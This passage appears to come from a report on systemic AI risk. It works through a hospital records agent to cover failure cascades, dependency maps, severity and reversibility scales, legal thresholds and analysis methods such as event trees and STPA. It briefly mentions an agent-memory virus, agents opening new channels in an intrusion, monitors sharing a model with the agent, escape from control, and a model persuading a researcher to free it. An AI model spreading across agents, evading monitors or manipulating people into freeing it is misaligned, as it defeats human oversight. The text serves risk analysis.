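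Small increases in R matter most when R is already close to 1. Raising R from 0.5 to 0.55 increases the average number of systems affected from 2 to 2.2, but raising it from 0.9 to 0.95 doubles that number. Suppose each failing hospital system sends bad data to nine others, and each of those accepts it one time in ten. R is then 0.9, and a failure affects ten systems on average. If every system gains one more such link, R rises to 1. Hospitals that connect their systems one at a time might see only small failures for years and conclude that the next connection is safe too.

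The same arithmetic shows why checks are valuable. If each receiving system rejects half the bad data it used to accept, R falls from 0.9 to 0.45, and the average failure affects fewer than two systems instead of ten.

The formula doesn't account for how the systems are connected. A laboratory system that sends data to every ward can cause many failures, while a clinic with few connections may cause none. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) tested an attack that spreads between the memories of AI agents, and found that 43 per cent of infected agents infected no others, while the most infectious 20 per cent caused 62 per cent of infections. R also fell as uninfected agents became scarce, so a value measured in the first hour would have overstated the later spread.

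Buffers and repair are also missing. A pharmacy that keeps yesterday's allergy list can work through a short outage without passing the problem on, and a hospital that removes bad notes within an hour sends out fewer of them. The supplier can include both in its estimate of R, but the total still doesn't show whether ten failures happen over an hour or a month. Computer simulations can add these details. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) advises estimating R separately for each deployment, because repeated contact, shared causes and limits on what agents may do can change the point at which a failure starts to spread widely.

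### Errors among interacting agents

Agents may pass on errors more readily than people do. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) argues that an agent typically accepts a flawed input as a valid starting point, whereas a human colleague might question it. If so, each system could accept a large share of the bad data it receives.

In *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks*, Niu, Shu and Zhao (2026) planted a false claim in one of six copies of the model grok-4.3 and counted how many of its direct contacts accepted it. Over 36 invented tasks, an average of 0.67 contacts accepted the claim when each agent had two contacts, 1.33 when each had four and 1.67 when each had five. A third of contacts accepted it in every arrangement, so the average passed 1 only because each agent had more contacts. In the 12 tasks that the researchers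 followed to the end, the claim reached 20 per cent of the other agents when each agent had two contacts, and 33 per cent when each had four or five.

These figures follow largely from the design. Each agent saw a stated reliability for its own source and for the false report, and always believed the one with the higher figure. Only two of the six sources were less reliable than the report, so there were soon no agents left that it could persuade. The experiment confirms that adding links raises R when each link carries the same traffic, but it cannot show how readily agents believe one another in ordinary work. The researchers' model also predicts that extra links leave R unchanged if each agent divides a fixed amount of communication among its contacts.

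In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested both routes on teams of agents that used one of three Qwen models to answer questions requiring facts from several documents. They inserted a factual error either into the input shared by all the agents or into one agent's input. Averaged over six ways of organising a team, the shared error lowered accuracy by 16 to 27 percentage points, depending on the model, and the single-agent error lowered it by about 2 to 4. The most accurate model was no safer, as the shared error lowered its accuracy by 21 to 33 points.

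For the records agent, this suggests that a wrong retention rule that reaches every hospital is a bigger concern than an error in one copy. But the teams stopped after answering each question, so a single error had little time to spread, whereas copies of the records agent might exchange notes for months. In the simulated populations of *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents* (2026), a false belief was harder to remove than to prevent.

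The two routes can also reinforce each other. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that agents built on the same model tend to share blind spots, so they are worse at catching each other's errors. In the example with nine links, if a shared model raised the chance of accepting bad data from 10 to 15 per cent, R would rise from 0.9 to 1.35.

### Drawing a dependency map

A dependency map shows what a service needs in order to work, and what each of those things needs in turn. The supplier could start with something hospitals cannot do without, such as checking a patient's allergies before prescribing. It would list the models, cloud services, data and outside suppliers that the task depends on, then the fallbacks and the people who could take over, and do the same for each item on the list. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) includes causes of failure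 that a technical diagram would probably omit, such as weak control over changes and uncertainty about whom to alert.

The most useful step is to compare each item with its fallback and look for anything that both need. For the records agent, the result might look like this:

| Part | Normal arrangement | Fallback | What both need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | model that finds duplicates | another company's model, which checks deletions | much the same training text |
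| Cloud | main data centre | backup data centre | one login service |
| Data | tonight's retention rules | last night's retention rules | one office that writes the rules |
| Supplier | daytime help desk | weekend contractor | one manager's permission to stop the agent |
| People | records clerks | temporary clerks | a readable copy of the records |

The map should also show where different hospitals rely on the same fallback. Suppose each of the 200 hospitals plans to hire ten temporary clerks from the same agency, which has 60. If they all need clerks at once, the agency can supply only six of them, and no hospital could find this out from its own map.

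Connections between systems often go unnoticed, partly because no one has a complete view of them. Tully and colleagues knew of no American organisation that could monitor the health of hospital technology nationwide in near real time. Companies may also not disclose what their products have in common. Kim and colleagues found that a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9 per cent of the questions that both got wrong, though the researchers knew of no public link between the two models. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) warns that having different vendors is weak evidence that two models are independent, since vendors train on overlapping public text, adapt the same base models and use the same tests. A map of connections also goes out of date when agents open new channels to one another, as they did in the Hugging Face intrusion.

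People are also poor at imagining chains of failure. In *Agent-Supported Foresight for AI Systemic Risks*, Fröhling, Giaconia and colleagues (2026) asked 42 experts and 42 laypeople to trace the consequences of four AI products, including a chatbot companion. For some products, as few as 24 per cent of the risks they listed were systemic, meaning wide-reaching and potentially cascading. AI agents produced many more systemic risks, but the researchers had filtered the agents' lists to keep the systemic ones, so the comparison favours the agents. Jackson draws a stronger conclusion from the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that some accidents are inevitable in complex systems whose parts depend closely on each other, because nobody can foresee every way that failures interact. A map of dependencies can still show that two data centres use the same login service, but it will not remove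 that problem.

### When sharing one system is safer

A supplier with one agent can monitor and test it thoroughly, and fix each fault once for everybody. Suppose this lowers each hospital's daily chance of failure to 0.02 per cent, compared with 0.1 per cent for separate agents that fail independently. The average number of hospitals failing each day drops from 0.2 to 0.04, but all 200 now fail together, about once in 14 years. The shared agent is then better unless a failure does more than five times as much harm per hospital when all 200 fail at once. The harm could be that much greater, because patients can go to a neighbouring hospital when only one fails.

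Kim and colleagues found a similar trade-off when they simulated a job market with real CVs. Employers who used the latest models hired better-suited people than employers who chose at random from a wider range of models, because accuracy outweighed diversity. Applicants who found work also got jobs they preferred, on average, when every employer used the same model. But when 20 employers each interviewed their top quarter of applicants, about 20 per cent of applicants got no interview, even though the employers chose their models at random. If each employer had instead ranked applicants independently at random, only 0.3 per cent would have got no interview. Some of the rejected applicants may have been unsuitable.

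Using several models costs money and adds parts that can fail. Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *More Agents, More Reliable?*, had three models read official web pages about nine chemicals and vote on which hazard warnings applied. Over ten runs per chemical, the vote corrected 36 of the 37 errors that individual models made. The remaining error got through when one model failed to respond, leaving two that had to agree. But the best model made no errors on its own. The researchers calculated that a 5 per cent failure rate in the vote-counting software would largely cancel the vote's advantage over the second-best model. With only nine chemicals, the study cannot show how often voting is worthwhile.

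Diversity among models helps more when someone selects for it. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues, 2026) found that the strongest combinations of forecasting models were accurate and less prone to the same errors. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* cites an experiment in which a majority vote among three AI-written versions of a program reduced average failures from about 387 to 131, and another in which combining models achieved less than half the gain expected if their errors were independent. A hospital that wants a second model to check deletions should therefore test both models on its own difficult records and see how often they make the same mistake.

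A single repair also may not fix a fault everywhere at once. CrowdStrike could issue one repair, but hospital staff still had to install it on one computer at a time. The supplier can reduce the risk from updates by sending each one to ten hospitals before the other 190. This will miss a fault that stays dormant until something triggers it, as Knight Capital's did.

Making the fallback different from the main system may be cheaper. Each hospital could store a nightly copy of its patients' allergies that staff can read without the agent, its model or the supplier's login service. It would have to keep old copies for some time, because if the agent had been slowly deleting allergy notes for a month, last night's copy would lack them too.

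## How severe and how reversible the harm is

A readable copy of last night's allergy list limits the harm a failing records agent can do. To grade the harm that remains, the supplier needs to know what kind it is, how many people it affects, how long it lasts and whether anyone can undo it.

Suppose the agent deletes 288,000 records in a day, as in the earlier example of a fault active at all 200 hospitals. The supplier restores 285,120 of them from the previous night's backup. Staff created the other 2,880, or 1 per cent, after that backup ran, so no copy exists. Meanwhile, 12 patients receive a drug that their missing records would have warned against. Nine recover within a week, two have lasting kidney damage and one dies.

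| | Records restored from backup | Records lost for good | Patients treated on wrong records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of harm | delays and extra work | missing medical information | physical injury |
| Number | 285,120 records | 2,880 records | 12 patients |
| Duration | two days | as long as a doctor might need the information | a week for nine patients, life for two, and one death |
| Can anyone undo it? | yes, apart from care that came too late | partly, by repeating tests and asking patients | for nine of the 12 |

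The mildest harm is also the most common. Restoring an allergy note on Sunday does not help an allergic patient who took penicillin on Saturday, but a supplier that counts only records would still report a 99 per cent recovery, the same figure it would report if nobody had died.

### Whether anyone can undo the harm

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) requires banks to set and test targets for how quickly they restore each critical system and how much recent data they can lose. Gomez, Ball and colleagues (2026) point out in *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* that these targets measure whether a service comes back, not whether anyone can reverse the outage's effects on customers.

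The paper proposes assessing recovery in four layers, each of which depends on the one before. For the records agent, the supplier would first check whether it can halt the deletions, which it should know within hours. It would then check whether it can still direct, change and shut down the agent, since an agent that has stopped deleting files may start again when someone switches it back on. The third layer is the technical state of the records and the model. The fourth is the state of society, such as whether patients still trust hospitals with their medical history, and this may take years to judge. The paper treats death as plainly irreversible, but a patient's death has no obvious place in these layers, so the supplier would do well to assess harm to patients separately.

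Gomez and colleagues give each layer a value D between 0 and 1, the share of the change that nobody can reverse. In the technical layer D is 2,880/288,000, or 0.01. But on the first morning the supplier may not know whether its backups are readable, so D could be as high as 1. The paper recommends working with the worst value the evidence allows, and lowering it as more becomes known. D also enters an estimate of the total damage:

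I = (C × N × D) + C_r

Here C is the cost per person or thing affected, N is the number affected, and C_r is the cost of returning to a workable state. If a lost record costs $500 on average and recovery costs $400,000, the estimate is $144.4 million on the first morning and $1.84 million once the supplier knows that D is 0.01. The $500 average doesn't show how much the records differ in value.

The argument for starting with the worst case comes from environmental economics. Arrow and Fisher showed in 1974 that an irreversible act is worth less than it seems when better information may arrive later, because it removes the chance to use that information. Suppose the supplier could save $20,000 by deleting its old backups, but there is a 1 per cent chance that they hold the only copy of records worth $1 million. Deleting them now gains $10,000 on average. If the supplier first spends $2,000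 to keep them for another week and check, it gains $17,800 on average, because it will still delete them in 99 cases out of 100 and will keep them in the other.

Whether harm is reversible can also depend on who has to reverse it. A rich hospital might call back 2,000 patients to repeat their tests, while a poor one with the same losses could not afford to. Gomez and colleagues accept that judgements about reversibility become political when the damage affects a whole society.

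### What 272 experts expected

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) compares 24 AI risks on a single severity scale. The comparison comes from a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The study had three rounds between September and November 2025, and 272 experts from 37 countries took part.

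The severity scale has five levels: negligible, minor, substantial, severe and catastrophic. It covers ten areas of harm: injury and death, damage to infrastructure, property and the environment, financial loss, toxic or malicious content, unequal treatment of different groups, and harm to democratic norms, privacy and people's rights. For physical harm, "substantial" means 1 to 99 casualties, "severe" runs up to a million deaths, and "catastrophic" means more than a million. A failure that kills 200 people therefore gets the same grade as one that kills 900,000. Financial losses are severe up to $10 billion and catastrophic from $100 billion, so a $50 billion loss fits neither level. The researchers acknowledge this gap, which appeared when they raised the catastrophic threshold after a pilot.

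Six of the 24 risks concern the safety and limits of AI systems, including misalignment, where a system pursues goals that conflict with human ones. Six are social, economic or environmental, such as unemployment. Three concern malicious use, and three concern discrimination and toxic content. There are two each for privacy and security, for misinformation, and for problems in how people interact with AI, such as relying on it too much.

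For each risk in their own field, experts spread 100 points across the five levels to show how likely each was by 2030. They did this first for a future in which organisations and governments take no additional measures against AI risks. These five risks had the highest average severity:

| Risk | Average severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophic harm | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
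| AI with dangerous capabilities, such as deception or weapons design | 3.49 | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% |
| Competition that leads developers or states to release unsafe AI | 3.49 | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% |
| People using AI for weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% |
| Concentration of power and unfair sharing of benefits | 3.47 | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% |
| False or misleading information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% |

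The averages are almost identical, so the order means little. They also don't show differences in the chance of the worst outcome. Misalignment is missing from the table, yet experts gave it about a 17 per cent chance of catastrophic harm, higher than for false information. Averaging also counts every step on the scale as equal, although going from minor to substantial may mean one more casualty, and going from severe to catastrophic may mean hundreds of thousands more.

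Saeri and colleagues warn that the percentages summarise experts' beliefs and are not calibrated frequencies. The 21.5 per cent figure also covers catastrophes such as a $100 billion loss or a global collapse of democracy, so it is not the chance of a million deaths. The experts may be more worried than most of their colleagues, because people who volunteer for a survey of AI risks tend to take them seriously. Respondents disagreed most about how likely catastrophic outcomes were, especially for risks with no past cases.

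The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 per cent chance of catastrophic harm. When they assumed that governments and companies would take cost-effective precautions, every estimate fell, but none fell below 5 per cent. The estimate for unsafe competition fell to 7 per cent. These estimates cannot be added or multiplied to find the chance of at least one catastrophe, because one event could belong to several categories and the risks may rise together.

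### Legal thresholds

Laws use similar words for much smaller harms. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, applies to developers of the most powerful AI models. It defines a catastrophic risk as a risk that such a model could contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The harm must also come about in certain ways, such as a model helping to make a biological weapon or evading its developer's control.

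The EU AI Act has a lower threshold for a "serious incident", which can be a single death or serious harm to one person's health. The term also covers serious harm to property or the environment, breaches of duties under EU law that protect fundamental rights, and serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. DORA, which applies to finance, has lower thresholds still, but a bank only has to class an incident as major if it also affects a critical service.

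| Scale and label | People | Money |
|---|---|---|
| DORA: major incident | more than 10% of clients, or more than 100,000 clients, affected | more than €100,000 |
| EU AI Act: serious incident | one death, or serious harm to one person's health | serious harm to property, with no figure |
| SB 53: catastrophic risk | more than 50 deaths or serious injuries | more than $1 billion in property damage |
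| Delphi study: catastrophic harm | more than 1 million deaths | more than $100 billion |

The scales also differ in how they weigh lives against money. SB 53 equates 50 deaths or serious injuries with $1 billion in damage, or $20 million per person. The Delphi scale equates a million deaths with $100 billion, or $100,000 per death. Neither figure was meant as a price, and Saeri and colleagues say their thresholds for different kinds of harm may not match. But comparing scenarios by their labels could badly mislead a planner, so it is safer to also record deaths, cost and duration.

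The 12 patients treated on wrong records would count as substantial harm on the Delphi scale but fall well short of SB 53's threshold of 50. The one death would make the outage a serious incident under the EU Act, if the Act's reporting rules cover the agent. If no patients were harmed, a two-day loss of records at 200 hospitals would probably not meet the Act's test for infrastructure, because the supplier reversed most of it. That is a strange result for an outage this large. Gomez and colleagues note that the Act requires irreversibility only for this category and does not use it to grade other kinds of harm. SB 53 does not mention irreversibility.

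### When to alert other countries

A law that applies only after harm is confirmed may also come too late. SB 53 requires developers to report the theft of a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, if the theft leads to death or injury. A developer can see that someone has copied the weights, but it may never learn who was hurt. By the time anyone can show that the theft led to harm, the thief may have passed the model on.

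To avoid this delay, Gomez and colleagues propose eight criteria for deciding whether an AI incident needs an international response. After checking that AI played a part and that the system is in scope, officials would immediately escalate three kinds of incident, even without proven harm: expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; the theft of weights from a dangerous model; and a developer's loss of control over its system. There is a precedent in public health, where governments must always notify the World Health Organization of four diseases, including smallpox.

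For other incidents, officials check whether the incident belongs to a pattern and whether harm has reached one of the top two of five severity levels. They then consider whether it is spreading across borders and whether permanent damage in one country will affect others. The last criterion covers near misses. If a pharmacist catches every allergy the agent missed in time, nobody is hurt, but suppliers in other countries may run agents with the same fault and would benefit from an alert.

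Grading severity under pressure is hard. The framework describes its fourth level, "severe", as serious and potentially lasting impact on individuals, organisations or systems. Lasting kidney damage in two patients seems to fit that description, but it counts as "substantial", one level lower, on the Delphi scale, even though both scales draw on the same earlier framework. Gomez and colleagues also report that language models and people disagreed 20 per cent of the time when rating the severity of incidents for an AI risk database. Nuclear regulators avoid part of this problem by separating the decision to notify other governments from the severity rating. A government must notify others of an accident if radiation could cross a border, whatever the accident's rating on the seven-level scale used to inform the public.

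Gomez and colleagues tried their criteria on ten real cases. Under the criteria, five warranted escalation, two an alert and three no action. In one of the alert cases, security researchers got into the database of a platform for AI agents in under three minutes. About 1.5 million access tokens were exposed, but the researchers reported the problem before anyone did much damage. The criteria worked less well on reports that the Israeli military had used AI to select targets with little human review. This was the gravest of the ten cases, but it was ruled out under the criteria because it was military, even though the framework is supposed to exclude no field. Gomez and colleagues chose the cases and applied the criteria themselves, so the exercise was more useful for finding such faults than for showing how officials would perform in a real emergency.

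### How rare extremes dominate an average

Imagine an AI model used by hospitals, banks and power companies. When it fails, the loss is $1 million in 90 per cent of cases, $100 million in 9.9 per cent and $100 billion in 0.1 per cent. The expected loss is the sum of each loss multiplied by its probability:

| Loss | Probability | Contribution to the expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 90% | $0.9 million |
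| $100 million | 9.9% | $9.9 million |
| $100 billion | 0.1% | $100 million |

The total is $110.8 million, and 90 per cent of it comes from an outcome that occurs once in a thousand failures. A company that has had 50 failures will probably not have seen that outcome. If it plans from its own records, it will leave out most of the expected loss.

The expected loss depends almost entirely on the probability of the largest loss, which is the number the company knows least about. The expected loss falls to about $21 million if that probability is 0.01 per cent and rises to about $1 billion if it is 1 per cent. Experience is little help in choosing between these figures, because even if the probability were 0.1 per cent, there would be more than a one-in-three chance that 1,000 failures included no $100 billion loss. The size of the largest loss is also a guess, and anyone who wants a particular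 risk to look important can imagine a worse outcome.

Bank regulators limit the argument by fixing a cut-off. Under the Basel II rules, banks calibrate their models to a loss that they expect to exceed in only one year in a thousand. A one-in-a-thousand cut-off for the failures in the table would be $100 million, because 99.9 per cent of them cost that much or less. The $100 billion loss falls outside it, and the cut-off would still be $100 million if that loss were $100 trillion. Such a cut-off is easier to apply than an expected loss, but it can leave out the outcome that matters most.

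Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, argue for precaution when a risk is extreme and its likelihood unknown. They are concerned with AI systems that escape human control, where a mistake might be permanent and no later success could make up for it. This is a good reason not to decide by the average outcome alone, but it does not establish how much precaution is enough, and precautions have drawbacks of their own.

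For some decisions a rough probability will do. Suppose a $2 million safeguard would halve the chance of the $100 billion loss when the model next fails. It pays for itself if the chance without it is above 1 in 25,000. The company then only has to judge whether the probability is above that figure, which may be possible even when experts disagree about the exact probability.

### Harm without a single event

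*Gradual disempowerment*, a 2025 paper by Kulveit and colleagues, is about a harm that, unlike those discussed so far, could build up while everything appears to work. As Saeri and colleagues summarise it, people have power partly because economies, states and cultures need their labour, thinking and consent. Workers can strike, customers can take their money elsewhere and citizens can vote. If AI replaces people in more of these roles, these checks may weaken.

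In the hospitals, this might begin when the records agent works well and managers stop replacing clerks who retire. After a few years nobody on the staff can tell whether the agent's decisions are right, so the hospitals accept whatever record-retention rules the supplier recommends. Patients who object speak to another agent. A strike by records clerks would once have forced managers to negotiate, but there are no clerks left. Each step saves money and would be easy to reverse on its own, but reversing all of them would mean recruiting and training a workforce while the hospitals stayed open.

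It is far from certain that people who lost their jobs would also lose power. Pensioners do little paid work, yet governments still court their votes. People might also use AI to understand policies, organise and defend their interests, and a slow change would leave time to pass laws. Defenders of the argument can reply that pensioners live in states that still depend on other people's work, and that extra time would help little if every hospital that kept its clerks had higher costs than those that replaced them with AI. The disagreement is largely about whether votes, laws and property rights would still protect people once those in power no longer needed most people's cooperation. No country has yet been in that position. Early signs, such as fewer clerks and cheaper administration, would look the same whether the change was harmful or harmless.

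Incident scales are poorly suited to this kind of harm. SB 53 refers to a single incident, and the EU Act's definition has no rule for combining many small ones. DORA, by contrast, makes banks combine incidents with the same apparent cause over six months, and Gomez and colleagues suggest windows of about 30 to 90 days, depending on the kind of cause. Their method flagged Grok, an AI model that produced up to 6,700 sexualised images an hour of people who had not consented, though many of the images would have fallen below the threshold if assessed one at a time. But these approaches still wouldn't count the loss of the records clerks, because a retirement isn't an incident and the process takes years.

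The Delphi study comes closer because its experts directly assessed the concentration of power, giving it an 18 per cent chance of causing catastrophic harm. But the study's five-year horizon is short for such a change, and Saeri and colleagues suspect that the experts found it easier to picture a catastrophic attack than a catastrophic social shift.

Slow harm has to be measured without waiting for an incident. Once a year, each hospital could have its own staff check a sample of the agent's deletions and run one ward's records without the agent for a day. If the work takes longer every year, or fewer people can do it, the hospital is losing its ability to manage without the agent, even if it has never made a serious mistake.

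## Tracing one failure through its consequences

The supplier has to know what a failure leads to before grading it. When the records agent deletes an allergy note, the file disappears at once, but the harm comes later, when a pharmacist finds no warning or a nightly backup saves the record without the note. People easily lose track of such chains, so planners use set procedures to follow them. A premortem starts from an imagined disaster and works back to its causes. A futures wheel traces the consequences that spread from a fault, and an event tree attaches probabilities to the steps. System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) examines who controls the agent and what they can see.

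### The premortem

In a premortem, people assume that a plan has already failed and explain how. The supplier could invite an engineer, the weekend help-desk contractor, a hospital pharmacist and a records clerk. A facilitator tells them that it is 1 March next year, that the agent has deleted allergy notes at 60 hospitals, and that two patients have died. Nobody may argue that this couldn't happen. Each person spends ten minutes alone writing down what went wrong. They then take turns reading out one reason at a time until there are none left, pick the reasons they can check, and assign each one to a named person.

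The clerk might write that she saw letters disappear in January and told her hospital's IT desk, which had no reason to tell the supplier. The engineer might write that the test data contained no twins, who share a surname and a birth date. A diagram of the system would show neither fact, and people can mention them more easily when the facilitator has asked them to explain a failure than when a colleague is defending a plan.

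Writing alone also helps. In open discussion, people lose ideas while they wait to speak and hold back ideas that others might judge (Govers, Šćepanović and Quercia, 2026, *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment*).

Supporters of the premortem usually cite a 1989 experiment by Deborah Mitchell, Edward Russo and Nancy Pennington on "prospective hindsight", which means explaining a future event as if it had already happened. The experiment varied whether an event was past or future, and whether it was described as certain or uncertain. People gave longer explanations for events described as certain, and a larger share of those explanations consisted of specific incidents. Whether the event was past or future made little difference. The experiment did not test whether the explanations were correct, whether teams that produced them made better plans, or whether premortems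 prevent failures. It does suggest that the facilitator should say the agent has deleted the notes, rather than that it might delete them.

The choice of participants affects which problems a premortem identifies. In *Anticipating Impacts*, Kieslich, Diakopoulos and Helberger (2023) asked 119 people in the EU to write short stories, set five years ahead, about harm from AI in news media. News consumers, technology developers and content creators expected different harms. If only the supplier's engineers attended a premortem, they would probably list many software faults but miss the clerk's unanswered report.

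A premortem produces a list of causes with no order or weight, and it covers only the disaster that the facilitator announced. A group asked to explain missing allergy notes has no reason to consider what would happen if the agent merged two patients' records, so the supplier may need a second session on a different disaster.

### The futures wheel

Planners can make a futures wheel with only paper and a pen. They write the fault in the middle and ask what happens next if it occurs. They write the answers in a ring around it, then ask the same about each answer. Three rounds are usually enough. Fröhling and colleagues tried a fourth in a pilot and found it redundant. In the last round, planners often return to the subject in the middle, which here is the agent itself.

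Suppose the fault is that the agent deletes allergy notes at 30 hospitals. Three of the chains might look like this:

| First-order effect | Second-order effect | Third-order effect |
|---|---|---|
| Pharmacists find blank allergy fields and ring family doctors | Patients wait longer for medicines and go home later | Wards fill up and ambulances queue outside |
| Doctors stop trusting blank allergy fields | They avoid penicillin even for patients who could safely take it | More patients get second-choice antibiotics, and resistant infections spread |
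| Nurses keep their own allergy lists on paper | New allergies never reach the official record | The agent has fewer details to tell patients apart, and deletes more files by mistake |

The wheel is useful for finding harm to people the original fault never touched, such as the patient in the ambulance, whose own record may be perfect. It is also useful for finding harm caused by the response to the fault. Avoiding penicillin and keeping paper lists are sensible precautions on one ward, but they cause trouble if 30 hospitals take them for months. In the last chain, the precaution makes the original fault worse, and a premortem about two deaths would be unlikely to uncover that loop.

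The wheel's main weakness is that a link only has to be plausible to be included. If each of three links holds half the time, the whole chain holds one time in eight, but the third ring can look as likely as the first. The wheel also gives no reason to spend money on one chain rather than another.

### The event tree

An event tree starts with a fault and follows it through a series of yes-or-no questions in the order they arise. Each answer has a probability, and multiplying the probabilities along a branch gives the chance of reaching the outcome at its end.

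For the records agent, the starting point is that it has begun to delete records it should keep. The supplier asks whether its monitor, a separate program that checks deletions, misses the fault. It then asks whether the backups are also damaged, and whether a clinician acts on a wrong record before anyone discovers the problem. Suppose the answers are yes 10, 20 and 30 per cent of the time. These figures are invented. The chance that all three go wrong is

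0.10 × 0.20 × 0.30 = 0.006, or 0.6 per cent.

Now suppose the monitor uses the same AI model as the agent. When the agent mistakes twins for one patient, the monitor often makes the same mistake and approves the deletion. If it misses half the faults instead of a tenth, the chance rises to 0.50 × 0.20 × 0.30, or 3 per cent. The table shows every branch for both monitors.

| Outcome once the agent starts deleting wrongly | Monitor on a different model | Monitor on the agent's model |
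|---|---|---|
| Monitor catches the fault | 90% | 50% |
| Monitor misses it, backups intact, no clinician acts on a wrong record | 5.6% | 28% |
| Monitor misses it, backups intact, a clinician acts on a wrong record | 2.4% | 12% |
| Monitor misses it, backups damaged, no clinician acts on a wrong record | 1.4% | 7% |
| Monitor misses it, backups damaged, a clinician acts on a wrong record | 0.6% | 3% |

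The worst outcome is five times as likely when the agent and its monitor share a model, although both diagrams show a monitor, a backup and a clinician. The supplier would get the lower probability if it used the general failure rate for such monitors and assumed that this one fails independently of the agent. That assumption is unsafe when the two share a model, because a single fault can make both fail, which is called a common-cause failure.

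The 20 per cent should be the chance that the backups are damaged when the monitor has missed the fault. This may be much higher than the chance on an ordinary day, because an unnoticed fault has more time to spread into the backups. If missed faults damage the backups half the time, the chance of the worst outcome rises from 3 to 7.5 per cent. Writing the condition beside each number ("given that the monitor missed it") makes it harder to use, by mistake, a figure from a situation in which everything else works.

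Testing the monitor can hide this problem. The supplier might delete 1,000 random files in a test copy of the records, find that the monitor flags 900 of them, and enter a 10 per cent miss rate in the tree. But the agent deletes files it classifies as duplicates, and a monitor with the same model will tend to classify them the same way. A useful test has to include the kinds of cases the agent gets wrong, such as twins and patients who have changed their names.

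The tree also shows which repair helps more. Suppose the supplier with the shared model can afford either a monitor on a different model or better-protected backups, which cut the chance of damage from 20 to 4 per cent. Either repair brings the chance of the worst outcome back to 0.6 per cent. But a clinician still acts on a wrong record in 15 per cent of faults with the better backups, compared with 3 per cent with the better monitor. The supplier could have identified both repairs with a premortem or a wheel, but could not have compared them that way.

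Koessler and Schuett doubt that event trees alone give much insight into catastrophic AI risks, because they reduce causes to a linear sequence of events that either happen or don't. A real monitor might catch the fault at 120 hospitals and miss it at 80. The tree also has no place for the nurses' paper lists, which feed back into the original fault. The supplier can add branches for partial success, but every new question can double the number of outcomes, so ten questions can give up to 1,024.

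### STPA and faults in control

Engineers developed STPA for complex systems, especially those with software. It is based on the idea that harm can come from the way parts interact, even if every part works as intended. Koessler and Schuett give an example from aircraft brakes, where the pilots, an automatic braking system and a hydraulic controller share control of the wheels. The wheel-speed signal may briefly read zero while the anti-skid system is working, and controllers that rely on this signal then act on false information about how the plane is moving.

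For the records agent, the analysis would go through these steps:

1. The supplier lists the losses it wants to prevent, such as an injured patient or a record that nobody can recover.
2. It lists the hazards, meaning states of the system that could lead to a loss. One is a screen that shows a record as complete when notes are missing. Turning each hazard around gives a constraint, in this case that no doctor should see an incomplete record without a warning.
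3. It draws the chain of control. The hospital's records office sets the retention rules, the supplier's engineers load them into the agent, and the agent changes the records. Information should flow back the other way, through deletion logs and complaints from wards.
4. It takes each instruction in the chain and asks how it could be unsafe. Someone may fail to give it, give it in the wrong circumstances, give it at the wrong time, or end it too soon or too late.
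5. It looks for the reasons, including missing or misleading feedback, and adds constraints to deal with them.

The fourth and fifth steps do most of the work. Applied to a single instruction, "freeze all deletions", they might produce this:

| How the instruction becomes unsafe | Example | Missing feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody gives it | Engineers leave the agent running while it deletes current records | The log counts deletions but doesn't show whether each file was due for deletion |
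| Someone gives it in the wrong circumstances | The freeze interrupts a merge, leaving half a patient's notes in each of two files | The control screen doesn't list merges in progress |
| It comes too late | The freeze begins after the nightly backup has replaced the last good copy | The technician on call can't see the backup schedule |
| It ends too soon | Engineers restart the agent while 40 hospitals still have the faulty version | Hospitals don't report which version they run |

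STPA shows that the freeze needs its own safeguards, such as a rule that the agent finishes any merge it has begun. Without this analysis, the supplier might have treated the freeze as a safe default.

STPA can also find failures in which nothing malfunctions. Suppose a hospital's records office decides to keep maternity notes for 25 years instead of ten and publishes the new rule on its intranet, but nobody tells the supplier. The agent deletes an 11-year-old file, as its instructions require. The monitor checks the deletion against the same old rule and approves it. An event tree that starts with a malfunction leaves this case out, and a premortem finds it only if a participant knows about the intranet page. STPA's control diagram has an arrow from the records office to the supplier, so the analyst has to ask what happens when the office sends no message.

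The diagram includes people, whom an AI system may influence. Koessler and Schuett imagine a researcher who becomes convinced, over many conversations, that a model is conscious, and gives it internet access to free it. A supplier that treated human approval as a fixed safeguard would miss this risk.

STPA takes a long time to learn and apply, and it has no standard procedure. Its inventors claim that it finds more causes of accidents than other techniques. Koessler and Schuett report that this claim is contested, and that STPA may find different causes rather than more. They therefore suggest starting with a simpler diagram called a bow tie, which has the unwanted event in the middle. The event's causes and the controls that should stop them go on the left, and its consequences and the controls that should limit them go on the right. The supplier could draw one in an afternoon and keep STPA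 for the parts where several people and programs share control.

### What companies were told to use in 2023

In their review, Koessler and Schuett recommended ten techniques, some more strongly than others. They strongly recommended the risk matrix, lists that classify risks, and the Delphi technique. They recommended bow ties, but only encouraged companies to try STPA. They mentioned event trees as one way to build scenarios.

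The authors assumed that companies already used some of these methods. Their clearest example was OpenAI, which had asked professional forecasters how delaying the launch of GPT-4 would affect competition. Some of the methods have since become features of commercial software. According to Govers and colleagues, Microsoft's AI platform produces reports that feed into the company's impact-assessment template, which resembles the checklists in the review. Two planning-software companies, Futures Platform and 4Strat, offer an AI-assisted futures wheel, and the European Commission uses 4Strat's product. Govers and colleagues say that nobody had tested whether the AI in such tools improves the assessments.

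### Language models as participants

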